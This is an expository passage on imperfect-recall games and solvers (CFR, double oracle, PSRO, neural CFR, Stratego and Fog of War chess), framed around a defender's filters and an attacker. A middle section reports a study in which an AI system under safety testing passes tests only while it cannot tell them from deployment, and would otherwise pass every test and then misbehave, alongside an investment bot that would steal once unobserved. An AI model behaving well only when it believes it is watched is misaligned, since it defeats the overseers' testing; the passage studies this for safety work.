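Philipp Wichardt published a counterexample of this kind in 2008. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues retell it as a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side twice, forgets the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match.

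They also prove that a zero-sum game with a gap of Δ between its minimax and maximin values can't have an approximate equilibrium with epsilon below Δ/2. In the two-check example, this means epsilon must be at least 1/8. Direct calculation gives a smallest possible epsilon of about 0.207, reached when each check inspects A with probability 0.71 and the attacker chooses evenly. If a solver reports a much smaller epsilon for this game, it must be allowing the checks to share a random draw.

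### The absent-minded driver

Some players can't tell whether they have already faced the same decision, which game theorists call absentmindedness. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1997. A driver on a road with two identical exits can't tell which one they have reached. The driver's payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both.

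A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Tossing a coin before the trip to choose between these plans gives an average of the two, which is never more than 1. But a driver who makes a fresh random choice at each exit, and continues with probability p, gets

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising separately at each exit helps because the driver then sometimes continues at one exit and leaves at the next, which no fixed plan can do.

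Kuhn's theorem therefore fails in both directions without perfect recall. In the example with two checks, there is a mixed strategy that no behaviour strategy can reproduce, and in the driver example, there is a behaviour strategy that no mixed strategy can reproduce.

The driver has no opponent, so the gain from randomising comes entirely from absentmindedness. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that a player who is forgetful but not absentminded, and who faces fixed odds, always has an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise.

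Identical copies of a stateless filter can face the same problem as the driver. Suppose the defender now needs only one of the two checks to inspect the right target, but both checks run the same program, which does not receive its position in the sequence as input. If each check tosses its own coin to choose between targets A and B, they stop three quarters of attacks. If they share one coin toss, they inspect the same target and stop only half. If the program does receive its position, the first check can always inspect A and the second B, which stops every attack without randomness.

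### What memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures the benefit of memory by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by the payoff without it. A driver who remembers passing the first exit gets 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3.

There are proven limits on how much memory can multiply the payoff of a single player with no strategic opponent. In the absent-minded driver game, the driver's best ending requires continuing once and exiting once. A driver without memory who does each with probability 1/2 reaches that ending a quarter of the time, so memory can multiply the payoff by at most 4.

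Forgetting information about chance events can also weaken a defence. Suppose requests come in n equally common types, and the defender succeeds only if two components both apply the treatment that matches the request's type. The first component sees the type but can't pass it on. The defence then succeeds with probability 1/n, compared with 1 if the second component knew the type. Berker and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that their limit for chance events is the best possible.

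In a single-player game with no chance events and no absentmindedness, memory doesn't help the player, because they can choose a fixed plan and assume they have followed it so far. In the two-check example, memory doubles the defender's guarantee because the attacker could predict a fixed plan.

A defender might be able to add memory at only a few decision points. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing the best points is NP-hard, even with a tool that instantly computes the optimal payoff for any choice of points.

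### When forgetting is useful

Perfect recall can leave both players worse off. In a game from the same paper, a customer can test an investment bot before trusting it with money. If the bot can't tell the test from a real investment, it cooperates because it might be caught stealing during the test, and the customer invests. If the bot can remember that the test is over, it would steal the money, so the customer doesn't invest.

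The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues applies a similar idea to safety testing. A tester runs an AI system in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. The system can't distinguish simulation from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests. In one example, misbehaving in deployment is worth 10 to the system, behaving well there is worth 1, and failing a test is worth 0. The tester runs up to two tests, and decides before each one, with probability 4/5, whether to run it. If the system behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

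(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

The first factor is the probability of reaching deployment. The payoff is highest when g is about 0.55, and the system then reaches deployment and misbehaves about 22 per cent of the time. A system that could recognise the tests would pass them all and then misbehave every time. The tester's protection therefore depends on the system being unable to tell the simulation from real use.

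### How hard forgetful games are to solve

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall can be solved in time polynomial in the game's size, but that the problem is NP-hard if even one player has imperfect recall.

The difficulty comes from products of probabilities, such as ab in the two-check example. A forgetful player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities it chooses, and Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show how to turn any polynomial into such a game. Finding the best strategy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial, which may also have many lower peaks.

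Researchers describe the difficulty with complexity classes. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| Δ₂ᴾ | A computer could find the answer in polynomial time if it had an instant solver for NP problems |
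| Σ₂ᴾ | A computer would need such a solver just to check a proposed solution |
| ∃ℝ | Do real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities? |
| PPAD | A solution always exists, by a fixed-point argument |
| PLS | A solution always exists, because step-by-step improvement must eventually stop |
| CLS | Both of the last two arguments apply |

The next table gives the main results. All but the first row allow a small error in the solution, because exact solutions can involve irrational probabilities.

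| Task with imperfect recall | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Decide exactly whether one player can reach a target payoff | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Decide approximately whether one player can reach a target payoff | NP-complete |
| Find the maximin value when only one side is forgetful | NP-complete |
| Find the maximin value when both sides are forgetful | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

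With perfect recall, a Nash equilibrium always exists, so the question of existence arises only when recall is imperfect. Deciding whether a single player with imperfect recall can achieve a target payoff is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, in a tree only three moves deep with three actions per decision. Finding an approximate answer is also NP-hard in general, because with payoffs from 0 to 1 it is NP-hard to tell whether a target is achievable or out of reach by a fixed margin of less than 1/8.

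These results concern the worst case as games grow, and a defender can still solve the two-check example by hand. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) give a method that runs in polynomial time when m, the total number of actions across all information sets, is fixed. But the running time includes a factor with m² in the exponent, which is already 100 for ten actions.

### Weaker solution concepts

Full solutions are often out of reach, so researchers also look for strategies that players can't improve by changing what they do at a single information set. This multiselves approach treats each information set as a separate player with the same goal.

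In the two-check example, one such solution has both checks and the attacker choosing evenly between A and B, which stops a quarter of attacks. In a much worse solution, both checks always inspect A and the attacker always attacks B, so the defender stops nothing. Neither check can improve this result alone, because if one switches to B, the other still inspects A and the attack gets through. A multiselves solution can therefore give the defender less than the maximin guarantee of 1/4.

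The same problem arises against an attacker who never adapts. If 90 per cent of attacks are on A, two checks that always inspect B stop 10 per cent of attacks. Switching only one check to A would reduce this to zero, while switching both would raise it to 90 per cent.

An absentminded player may reach the same information set more than once, so we must also choose how to model a change of action there. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the player assumes that it makes the same change every time it reaches that information set. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it assumes that it deviates only once. Suppose an absentminded driver gets 6 for passing two exits and taking the third, and 0 otherwise. Always taking the first exit is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who continues only once takes the second exit and still gets 0. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because continuing with probability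 2/3 at every exit gives an expected payoff of 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 8/9.

| Concept | Does it always exist? | Finding one for a single player | Several players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Only for a single player | At least as hard as the NP-complete target problem | Deciding existence is Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| EDT equilibrium | Only for a single player, or without absentmindedness | PLS-complete if the number of actions per decision is fixed | Deciding existence is Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
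| CDT equilibrium | Yes | CLS-complete | Finding one is PPAD-complete |

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria are the same. In single-player games, a CDT equilibrium is easy to approximate to moderate precision, and a proposed one is easy to check.

### Algorithms for forgetful players

The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues contains the first benchmark suite for single-player problems with imperfect recall, covering simulated testing, searches under privacy limits and random games. The team compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for the true optimum, with faster methods that search for CDT equilibria. The table gives results for five of the methods on 61 problems. The final column shows how often each method matched the best payoff any method found.

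| Method | Converged | Matched the best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| Regret matching with the CFR+ reset | 90% | 70% |

Gurobi didn't finish on problems with more than about 100,000 positions. On a testing problem with four million positions, regret matching with the reset took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45.

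Regret matching's advantage over AMSGrad is less clear. AMSGrad converged more often, but the team gave it the best of 27 settings for each problem. Regret matching needs no tuning. On a search problem with 2.2 million positions, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while regret matching with the reset took over three hours and reached 16.36.

None of the faster methods guarantees a good result, and the paper includes a constructed problem on which they all produce an arbitrarily bad strategy. The benchmark also fixes everyone else's behaviour in advance, so a defender could use these methods to find a good reply to known attack frequencies, but not to compute a worst-case guarantee.

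### A shared random seed

The simplest fix for the two-check example is to give both checks the same random draw. Each check can compute the draw from a secret key and a request identifier available to both, so they don't need to communicate during the request. This lets the defender use any mixed strategy, so the maximin and minimax values are both 1/2.

The checks need a fresh draw for each request, because an attacker can learn a fixed one from early attempts. An attacker who obtains the key can predict every draw. If this happens with probability r, the shared draw stops (1 − r)/2 of attacks, so it beats independent draws when r is below 1/2.

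A shared seed coordinates the components' choices but doesn't pass one component's observations to another. In the example with n types of request, the second component still doesn't receive the type, so the success rate stays at 1/n. The components may also need different roles. In the example where one inspection is enough, a shared coin toss does worse than two separate ones.

### Team games and the team belief DAG

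When a defence has many components and several stages, finding the best way to use a shared random draw is a separate problem. A team-maxmin equilibrium is a team's best strategy when its members randomise independently. If they can coordinate their random choices before play but can't communicate during it, the solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation.

*Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) compares how hard the correlated and independent versions are to compute. Both are NP-complete against a single opponent with perfect recall. When two teams face each other, the correlated version is Δ₂ᴾ-complete and the independent version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder. Correlation therefore gives the defender a better guarantee without making the calculation harder by this measure.

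Their method replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator who remembers its own instructions but otherwise knows only what the whole team knows. It builds a diagram of the coordinator's decisions in three repeated steps:

1. List the positions that are possible given the coordinator's instructions and the team's common knowledge. This list is called a belief.
2. For each belief, list every possible instruction. An instruction specifies an action for each information set that a team member might be in.
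3. Work out which positions could follow, and split them into groups that the whole team can tell apart. Each group is a new belief.

Different routes can lead to the same belief, so the result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is like a tree whose branches can rejoin. The coordinator has perfect recall, so CFR keeps its usual guarantee on this graph.

In the two-check example, the coordinator has one decision point for the first check and two for the second, one for each instruction it could have given the first. It can therefore choose A or B with equal probability, tell the first check to inspect it, and then tell the second to inspect the same one. The checks can carry this out with a shared random seed.

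The graph can become exponentially large when team members have private information. If a component sees one of ten alert levels and has two possible actions, a complete instruction must specify an action for each level, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible instructions for that component alone.

Zhang and colleagues used poker and dice games to compare the method with column generation, an older approach that builds up a team's strategy by repeatedly solving for best responses. The table shows how long each method took to bring the team's exploitability below a thousandth of the payoff range.

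| Three-player game | CFR on the belief DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 6,477 endings | 0.02 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Leduc poker, 775,148 endings | 11 seconds | More than 6 hours |
| Kuhn poker with 8 cards | 4.7 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Kuhn poker with 12 cards | Ran out of memory | 0.84 seconds |

The last game has only 17,160 endings, far fewer than the larger Leduc game has. But each player can hold any of 12 cards, so many more instructions are possible. The belief DAG is therefore a good choice for a defence whose components share most of what they see, even if the game is large. Column generation suits components with a lot of private information.

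### When CFR still works

CFR can give misleading results when run directly on a game with imperfect recall. When it calculates the value of an action, it leaves out the probabilities of the player's own earlier choices. This is harmless with perfect recall, because every position in an information set follows the same earlier choices by that player, so the omission only rescales the values.

In the two-check example, the second check's information set contains positions that follow different choices by the first check. If the attacker chooses A with probability q, CFR gives the second check a value of q for inspecting A and 1 − q for inspecting B, whatever the first check does. If the attacker is equally likely to choose A or B and the first check always inspects A, CFR treats the second check's options as equally good, even though inspecting B would never stop an attack.

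Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, identified a class of games, called well-formed games, in which this problem doesn't arise. If a player in a well-formed game can't tell two positions apart because of forgetting, each way the game can continue from one has a counterpart from the other, and the payoffs and the probabilities from chance and the opponent differ only by constant factors. An action that does well at one position therefore does well at the other, and CFR's regret bound carries over to the version of the game with perfect recall.

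For example, a defender could remember the total number of alerts over two hours but forget how many came in each hour. The game is well-formed if none of the later events, the payoffs or the attacker's behaviour depends on the hourly figures. The two-check game is not well-formed, because inspecting A at the second check can stop an attack if the defender inspected A at the first check, but cannot if the defender inspected B.

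Lanctot and colleagues also give a regret bound for skew well-formed games, a wider class in which the payoffs need to match only approximately.

Games with A-loss recall, in which a player's memory gaps all come from forgetting its own actions, are also manageable. A single player can find an optimal strategy for them in polynomial time, according to the 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues, which cites Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan's *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) among other works. The two-check game belongs to this class because, at the second check, the defender forgets only what it did at the first. The defender can easily find a best response to a known attacker, but that doesn't mean the game has an equilibrium.

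### Forgetting on purpose to save memory

Game solvers sometimes make players forget earlier information so that a large game will fit in memory, which is called imperfect-recall abstraction. If a defender sees one of ten alert levels at each of five stages, there are 100,000 possible alert histories. Keeping only the last two levels reduces this to 100, which leaves room for a more detailed description of the current situation. Libratus used this kind of abstraction.

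A 2009 study by Kevin Waugh and colleagues, cited by Berker and colleagues, found that a more detailed abstraction of a zero-sum game can produce a worse strategy for the full game.

In 2016, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm proved bounds on the error that an imperfect-recall abstraction introduces. Their bounds apply to a class of games that extends skew well-formed games by also allowing chance probabilities to differ between positions that a player cannot tell apart. A defender can then solve the smaller game, use that strategy in the full one, and know the most it could lose. According to Berker and colleagues, finding the abstraction with the smallest error bound is NP-hard.

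The defender can also measure the loss directly by fixing the computed strategy and finding the attacker's best response in the full game. If the attacker has perfect recall, this takes a single pass through the game tree, so it may be practical even when solving the full game is not.

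## Solving games too large to write out

CFR must store regrets for every decision point, and a linear program must represent the whole game. Many attack problems are too large for either method. An attacker who can send any text has more possible attacks than anyone could list, and a long intrusion can unfold in more ways than a computer can store. Solvers for such games build up a small game from best responses, replace tables with neural networks, or analyse only the part of the game in progress. Except where noted, the methods below are for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

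### Double oracle

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced double oracle in 2003. It starts with a restricted game, in which each player has only a few strategies, and repeats two steps:

1. Solve the restricted game exactly.
2. Find each player's best response in the full game to the other's restricted solution, and add it if it is new.

The algorithm stops when neither player has a better response outside the restricted game. At that point the restricted solution is also an equilibrium of the full game.

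The table works through this for the two-filter example, starting from filter 1 and attack 1. The figures in brackets are the attack success rates that the best responses produce.

| Round | Filters | Attacks | Restricted solution | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Filter 1, attack 1 | Attack 2 (0.7) | Filter 1 (0.1) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | Filter 1, attack 2 | Attack 2 (0.7) | Filter 2 (0.2) |
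| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Filter 1 with probability 0.4, attack 1 with probability 0.5 | Either (0.4) | Either (0.4) |

The two bracketed figures in each row are upper and lower limits on the game's value. With their current mixes, the defender loses at most the first figure and the attacker gains at least the second. The value is therefore between 0.1 and 0.7 after round 1, between 0.2 and 0.7 after round 2, and exactly 0.4 after round 3. A defender can stop early once the limits are close enough.

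Double oracle eventually adds every strategy in this small game to the table, but in a larger game it may never add the weak ones. Suppose the defender also has a third filter, and attack 1 succeeds against it 50 per cent of the time and attack 2 succeeds 80 per cent. Double oracle never adds this filter, because filter 1 or filter 2 is better in every round.

Searching against the whole mix of filters also finds attacks that testing one filter at a time would miss. One is the third attack in an earlier example, which succeeds half the time against either filter. Double oracle adds it after round 3 and then finds the correct value of 0.5.

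The defence can get worse from one round to the next. Suppose instead that the third attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time against filter 1 and every time against filter 2. Filter 1 alone concedes at most 0.7. In round 3 the defender switches to the 40-60 mix, which concedes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84 to the third attack, so a defender who stopped there would be worse off than after round 1. Once the algorithm adds the third attack, it finds the best mix, which runs filter 1 eight times in nine and concedes 0.644.

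In the worst case, double oracle has to add every strategy in the game. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that double oracle can take exponentially many rounds in partially observable stochastic games, the format used earlier for intrusion response.

### Policy-space response oracles

Finding an exact best response may itself be too hard in a large game. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, usually train an approximate one by reinforcement learning. Each player has a population of policies, which are complete rules for playing the game, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

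1. Play every defender policy against every attacker policy many times, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mix over each population. The rule for choosing it is called the meta-strategy solver.
3. Train a new policy for each player against the other's mix, which stays fixed during training.
4. Add the new policies. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when the estimated gain from deviating falls below a threshold.

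If the meta-strategy solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the table, PSRO is double oracle with learned responses. If the solver weights all past policies equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour.

A Nash mix can be a poor training target because it may give zero probability to most policies in the population. In round 2 of the trace above, the attacker's mix contains only attack 2, so a new filter trained against it could be weak against attack 1. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a solver that keeps a minimum probability on every policy.

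The number of test runs needed to fill the payoff table grows quickly. With 20 policies on each side, the table has 400 entries, and by the earlier calculation, keeping errors within 0.05 would take about 775,000 runs. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point out in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that the simulator may also not match the real situation, and that the table covers only some of the possible strategies. Running more tests on the same policies would not correct either of these sources of error.

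The stopping rule has a similar weakness. A trained attacker's success rate gives only a lower bound on what the defence concedes, because a better attacker may exist. If training in the example above finds only attacks 1 and 2, PSRO will stop at the 40-60 mix and report a worst case of 0.4, although the missing attack would succeed at a rate of 0.5 or 0.84. Bighashdel and colleagues call this a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that the search found no better response with the computing effort available.

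### Variants of PSRO and a failure

Rectified PSRO, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or ties. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proved that this method can stop without finding an equilibrium. The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats each of the others but wins only 0.4, compared with 1 for an ordinary win.

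Starting from rock, the algorithm adds paper and then scissors, and the restricted equilibrium plays all three equally. Rock now trains only against rock and scissors, where rock earns an average of 0.5 and the fourth move earns 0.4. Training rock therefore produces rock again, and the same is true of paper and scissors. The algorithm adds nothing and stops, although the fourth move would win 0.4 against every move in the final mix. Standard PSRO trains against the whole mix, where the original three moves earn 0 on average, so it finds the fourth move in the next round. The same failure could affect a defender who trained each filter only on attacks it already stops.

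Other variants try to save time by training several policies at once. An early parallel version requires the number of policies to be set in advance, and its later policies must keep adjusting as earlier ones change. McAleer and colleagues' Pipeline PSRO freezes the earliest unfinished policy when it stops improving. Later policies train against those before them in the meantime, so they are already partly trained when their turn comes. This method keeps PSRO's convergence guarantee.

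Anytime PSRO prevents exploitability from rising between rounds, provided the best responses are accurate. It chooses the defender's mix against an opponent who can use any strategy in the full game, not only those already in the table. In the example where the worst case rose to 0.84, it would find the mix with a worst case of 0.644 as soon as both filters were available. The method suits problems where the defender has a few fixed safeguards and the attacker has many options.

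PSRO normally draws one policy before play and follows it throughout, so it may need a very large population of policies to reproduce a strategy that randomises repeatedly. Extensive-form double oracle instead combines actions from different policies at each information set. It can form all 1,024 sequences of two filters across ten checkpoints from two policies, one that always runs filter 1 and one that always runs filter 2.

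### Neural versions of CFR

Noam Brown and colleagues introduced Deep CFR in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018). Deep CFR replaces CFR's table of regrets with a neural network that estimates them from a description of the situation. In each iteration, the program samples parts of the game tree, stores the regrets it observes, and retrains the network on samples from all iterations so far. A second network learns the average strategy, the strategy to deploy.

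Sampling makes the estimates noisy, as in Monte Carlo CFR. For example, suppose a program samples one action at each decision, and a player chooses evenly between two actions ten times in a row. The program will reach a given decision after those choices once in 1,024 episodes on average, and must multiply the result by 1,024 to correct for this.

A method called DREAM reduces this noise by learning a baseline estimate b of each action's value. If the program samples an action with probability s and observes payoff u, it uses

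b + (u − b)/s

and it uses b alone when it doesn't sample the action. Suppose an action always pays 0.5 and s is 0.1. Without a baseline, the estimate is 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0.45, it is 0.95 or 0.45. Both versions average 0.5, but the baseline reduces the variance by a factor of 100. ESCHER, a later method, avoids the division altogether by calculating regrets directly from learned values, which means those values must be accurate.

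*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends neural CFR to the faster variants described earlier. Those variants shrink or reset the running total at every iteration, so a network can't learn the total just by averaging old samples. Instead, each new network is trained on the previous network's output, with negative values set to zero and the rest discounted, plus the latest sampled result. The predictive version trains another network to forecast the next result.

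They also stop weighting regrets by the probability that the opponent's choices lead to the decision. In a long game, that probability can be tiny and vary greatly between decisions, which makes the weighted regrets hard for a network to learn.

The new methods approached equilibrium faster than Deep CFR and DREAM in most of the eight small games tested. On a larger poker game, the team played each program against five rule-based opponents. The two new methods won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. Beating five fixed opponents is weak evidence of worst-case performance, for the reasons given in the first section. The team did not compare its methods with ESCHER.

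### Policy gradients and regularisation

Policy-gradient methods adjust a strategy in small steps towards actions that have led to better results. If both players do this without any safeguard, they can chase each other in circles. The formula from the first section shows why:

success rate = 0.4 − (p − 0.4)(q − 0.5)

Here p is the probability of filter 1 and q is the probability of attack 1. If both players take steps of size η in the direction that helps them, the updates are

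- p ← p + η(q − 0.5)
- q ← q − η(p − 0.4)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². The players therefore spiral outwards until they reach the limits of 0 and 1, however small the steps are.

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. With a pull of strength α towards an even mix, the updates become

- p ← p + η(q − 0.5) − ηα(p − 0.5)
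- q ← q − η(p − 0.4) − ηα(q − 0.5)

The players now spiral inwards if η is less than 2α/(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, this limit is about 0.198, and the players settle at p = 0.401, where the defender's exploitability is only 0.0005. A weaker pull would bring them closer to the equilibrium but would require smaller steps. The usual approach is therefore to start with a strong pull and large steps and reduce both over time.

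Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this idea at every decision. Its new strategy is the π that maximises

Σₐ π(a)v(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

where v(a) is the value of action a, ρ is the reference strategy and πₜ is the current one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours better actions, the second keeps the strategy near the reference, and the third limits the size of the change. The solution is

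πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(ηv(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

In the earlier CFR example, the attacker started with an even mix and found that attack 2 did better by 0.1. Regret matching switched the attacker entirely to attack 2. With α = 0.1 and η = 1, magnetic mirror descent raises the probability of attack 2 only from 50 to 52.3 per cent.

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which Julien Perolat and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the reference strategy fixed until the players' strategies settle, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. Both methods aim for a good final strategy, so unlike Deep CFR, they don't need a second network for the average strategy.

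### Comparing the families by exact exploitability

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that ordinary policy-gradient methods are unsuitable for games with hidden information. The five test games were liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information sets, which is large enough to need learning, but its exploitability can still be calculated exactly in 30 to 90 seconds.

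The team tested seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five combinations again with ten new seeds. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. The new seeds prevented lucky runs in the first stage from inflating the final results.

| Algorithm | Family | Exploitability results |
|---|---|---|
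| Magnetic mirror descent, PPO and PPG | Generic policy gradients | Best overall and roughly equal to each other |
| R-NaD | Regularised self-play | Close in some games, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close in some games, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly poor, though some runs solved one game |
| ESCHER | Neural CFR | Uncompetitive in all five games |

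PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and PPG (phasic policy gradient) are standard reinforcement-learning methods that were not designed to find equilibria. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that these methods looked weak in earlier studies because researchers used too little regularisation. Single-agent problems usually need much less regularisation than imperfect-information games do.

The result is good evidence for trying a simple method first, but it doesn't establish a general ranking. Four of the five games are similar, and the team tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play. More training or different settings might have helped the weaker methods. The team had predicted that the competing methods would do worse, so it asks readers to scrutinise how it tuned them. Some of the team had also helped to develop magnetic mirror descent.

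By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that two older policy-gradient methods performed worse than neural CFR in all but the simplest games. The studies don't conflict directly, because neither compared the new deep CFR variants with well-tuned PPO or magnetic mirror descent. It is still unknown which of these is better.

### Why a subgame cannot be solved in isolation

A chess program can analyse the current position without considering how the players reached it. In a game with hidden information, the best move also depends on what the opponent would have done in other situations.

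Suppose the attacker in the two-filter example secretly picks an attack before the defender chooses a filter. At equilibrium, the attacker uses each attack half the time. If the defender starts its analysis from its own move and treats those probabilities as fixed, both filters give the attacker an average success rate of 0.4, so always running filter 2 looks as good as any other choice. But the probabilities are not fixed, because an attacker who expects filter 2 will switch to attack 1 and succeed at a rate of 0.6.

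Search methods handle this with public beliefs. A public belief is the probability distribution over the hidden facts that an outside observer would hold, given the events both players have seen and the strategies they are using. Here the observer sees nothing, so the public belief is simply q, the probability of attack 1. The best reply to that belief concedes

min(0.7 − 0.6q, 0.2 + 0.4q)

The attacker's earlier choice amounts to picking the public belief, q = 0.5, that makes this as large as possible. Given the value of every public belief, a program can therefore plan the early part of a game without searching to the end. It still has to choose its later moves in a way the opponent can't exploit.

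### Safe re-solving

Safe re-solving recalculates the rest of a strategy during play without making it more exploitable. The program records how much the opponent could obtain under the old strategy from each hidden situation they might be in. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent can, in each of those situations, either take the recorded amount or play on against the new strategy. If the opponent never gains by playing on, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

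In the example, only the old 40-60 mix limits both attacks to 0.4, so the solver must return to it. If the defender instead proposed to run filter 2 every time, an attacker who has chosen attack 1 would play on and get 0.6.

The method may not improve the strategy. If the old mix was 50-50, the recorded amounts are 0.35 for attack 1 and 0.45 for attack 2. Any change to the filter probabilities would raise one of them, so the solver keeps the 50-50 mix and its exploitability of 0.05. Re-solving is more useful when the old strategy was calculated from a simplified model and the new calculation can use more detail.

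DeepStack, which beat professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, used this approach. It solved a few moves ahead with CFR and estimated the values beyond that point with a neural network. ReBeL, described in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), learned values for public beliefs through self-play and was tested on hold'em and liar's dice. Student of Games, published by Martin Schmid and colleagues in 2023, used one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It expanded the game tree while CFR was solving it.

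These methods become impractical when there are too many hidden possibilities. A hold'em player can have 1,326 different hands, few enough for a program to keep a probability for each. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).

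### Stratego and Fog of War chess

DeepNash, the first strong Stratego program, avoided the problem by doing almost no search. Perolat and colleagues trained it with a neural version of R-NaD, and *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it reached the top three on the Gravon online platform.

Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos added search and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Its training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. It learned by self-play while the team reduced regularisation and step size together, as described above. When the team reduced regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

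During play, Ataraxos doesn't list every possible arrangement of the opponent's pieces. It chooses a move in four steps:

1. A second network, trained on self-play games, generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces.
2. The program plays out each candidate move from those arrangements, using its own strategy for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
4. It makes one more magnetic mirror descent update at the current decision, and draws its move from the result.

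The arrangements are those a copy of Ataraxos would be likely to choose, so an opponent with a very different style could mislead the search. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for such weaknesses against a program that did not adapt to him. His match is therefore better evidence of robustness than a match against fixed programs, but 20 games can't rule out a weakness he missed.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Earlier search methods must consider every position that the players can't rule out through common knowledge, which includes what each knows about the other's knowledge. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million such positions, but Fog of War chess can have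 10¹⁸.

Obscuro drops a position when it can infer that its opponent can infer that Obscuro has ruled the position out. It samples a few hundred of the positions consistent with its observations and builds a small game from them. It solves this game with predictive CFR+ and expands the most relevant parts until time runs out. Obscuro scored 85.1 per cent over 1,000 games against the best earlier program. Zhang and Sandholm conclude from its matches against people, including the top-ranked player, that it is superhuman.

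Obscuro's search is not always theoretically sound, because a position it discards can still matter. The program also uses CFR's latest strategy instead of its average and considers at most the three most probable moves. These shortcuts improved its play, but a security defender should be cautious about copying them, because the earlier experiments showed that the latest strategy can be predictable.

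Superhuman play does not always require search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy gradients to train a program for a real-time strategy game with a partly hidden map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The best version used a running average of the network's parameters. Sokota and colleagues also found that such an average was at least as strong as the latest parameters and more consistent between runs.

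### Solver variants discovered by language models

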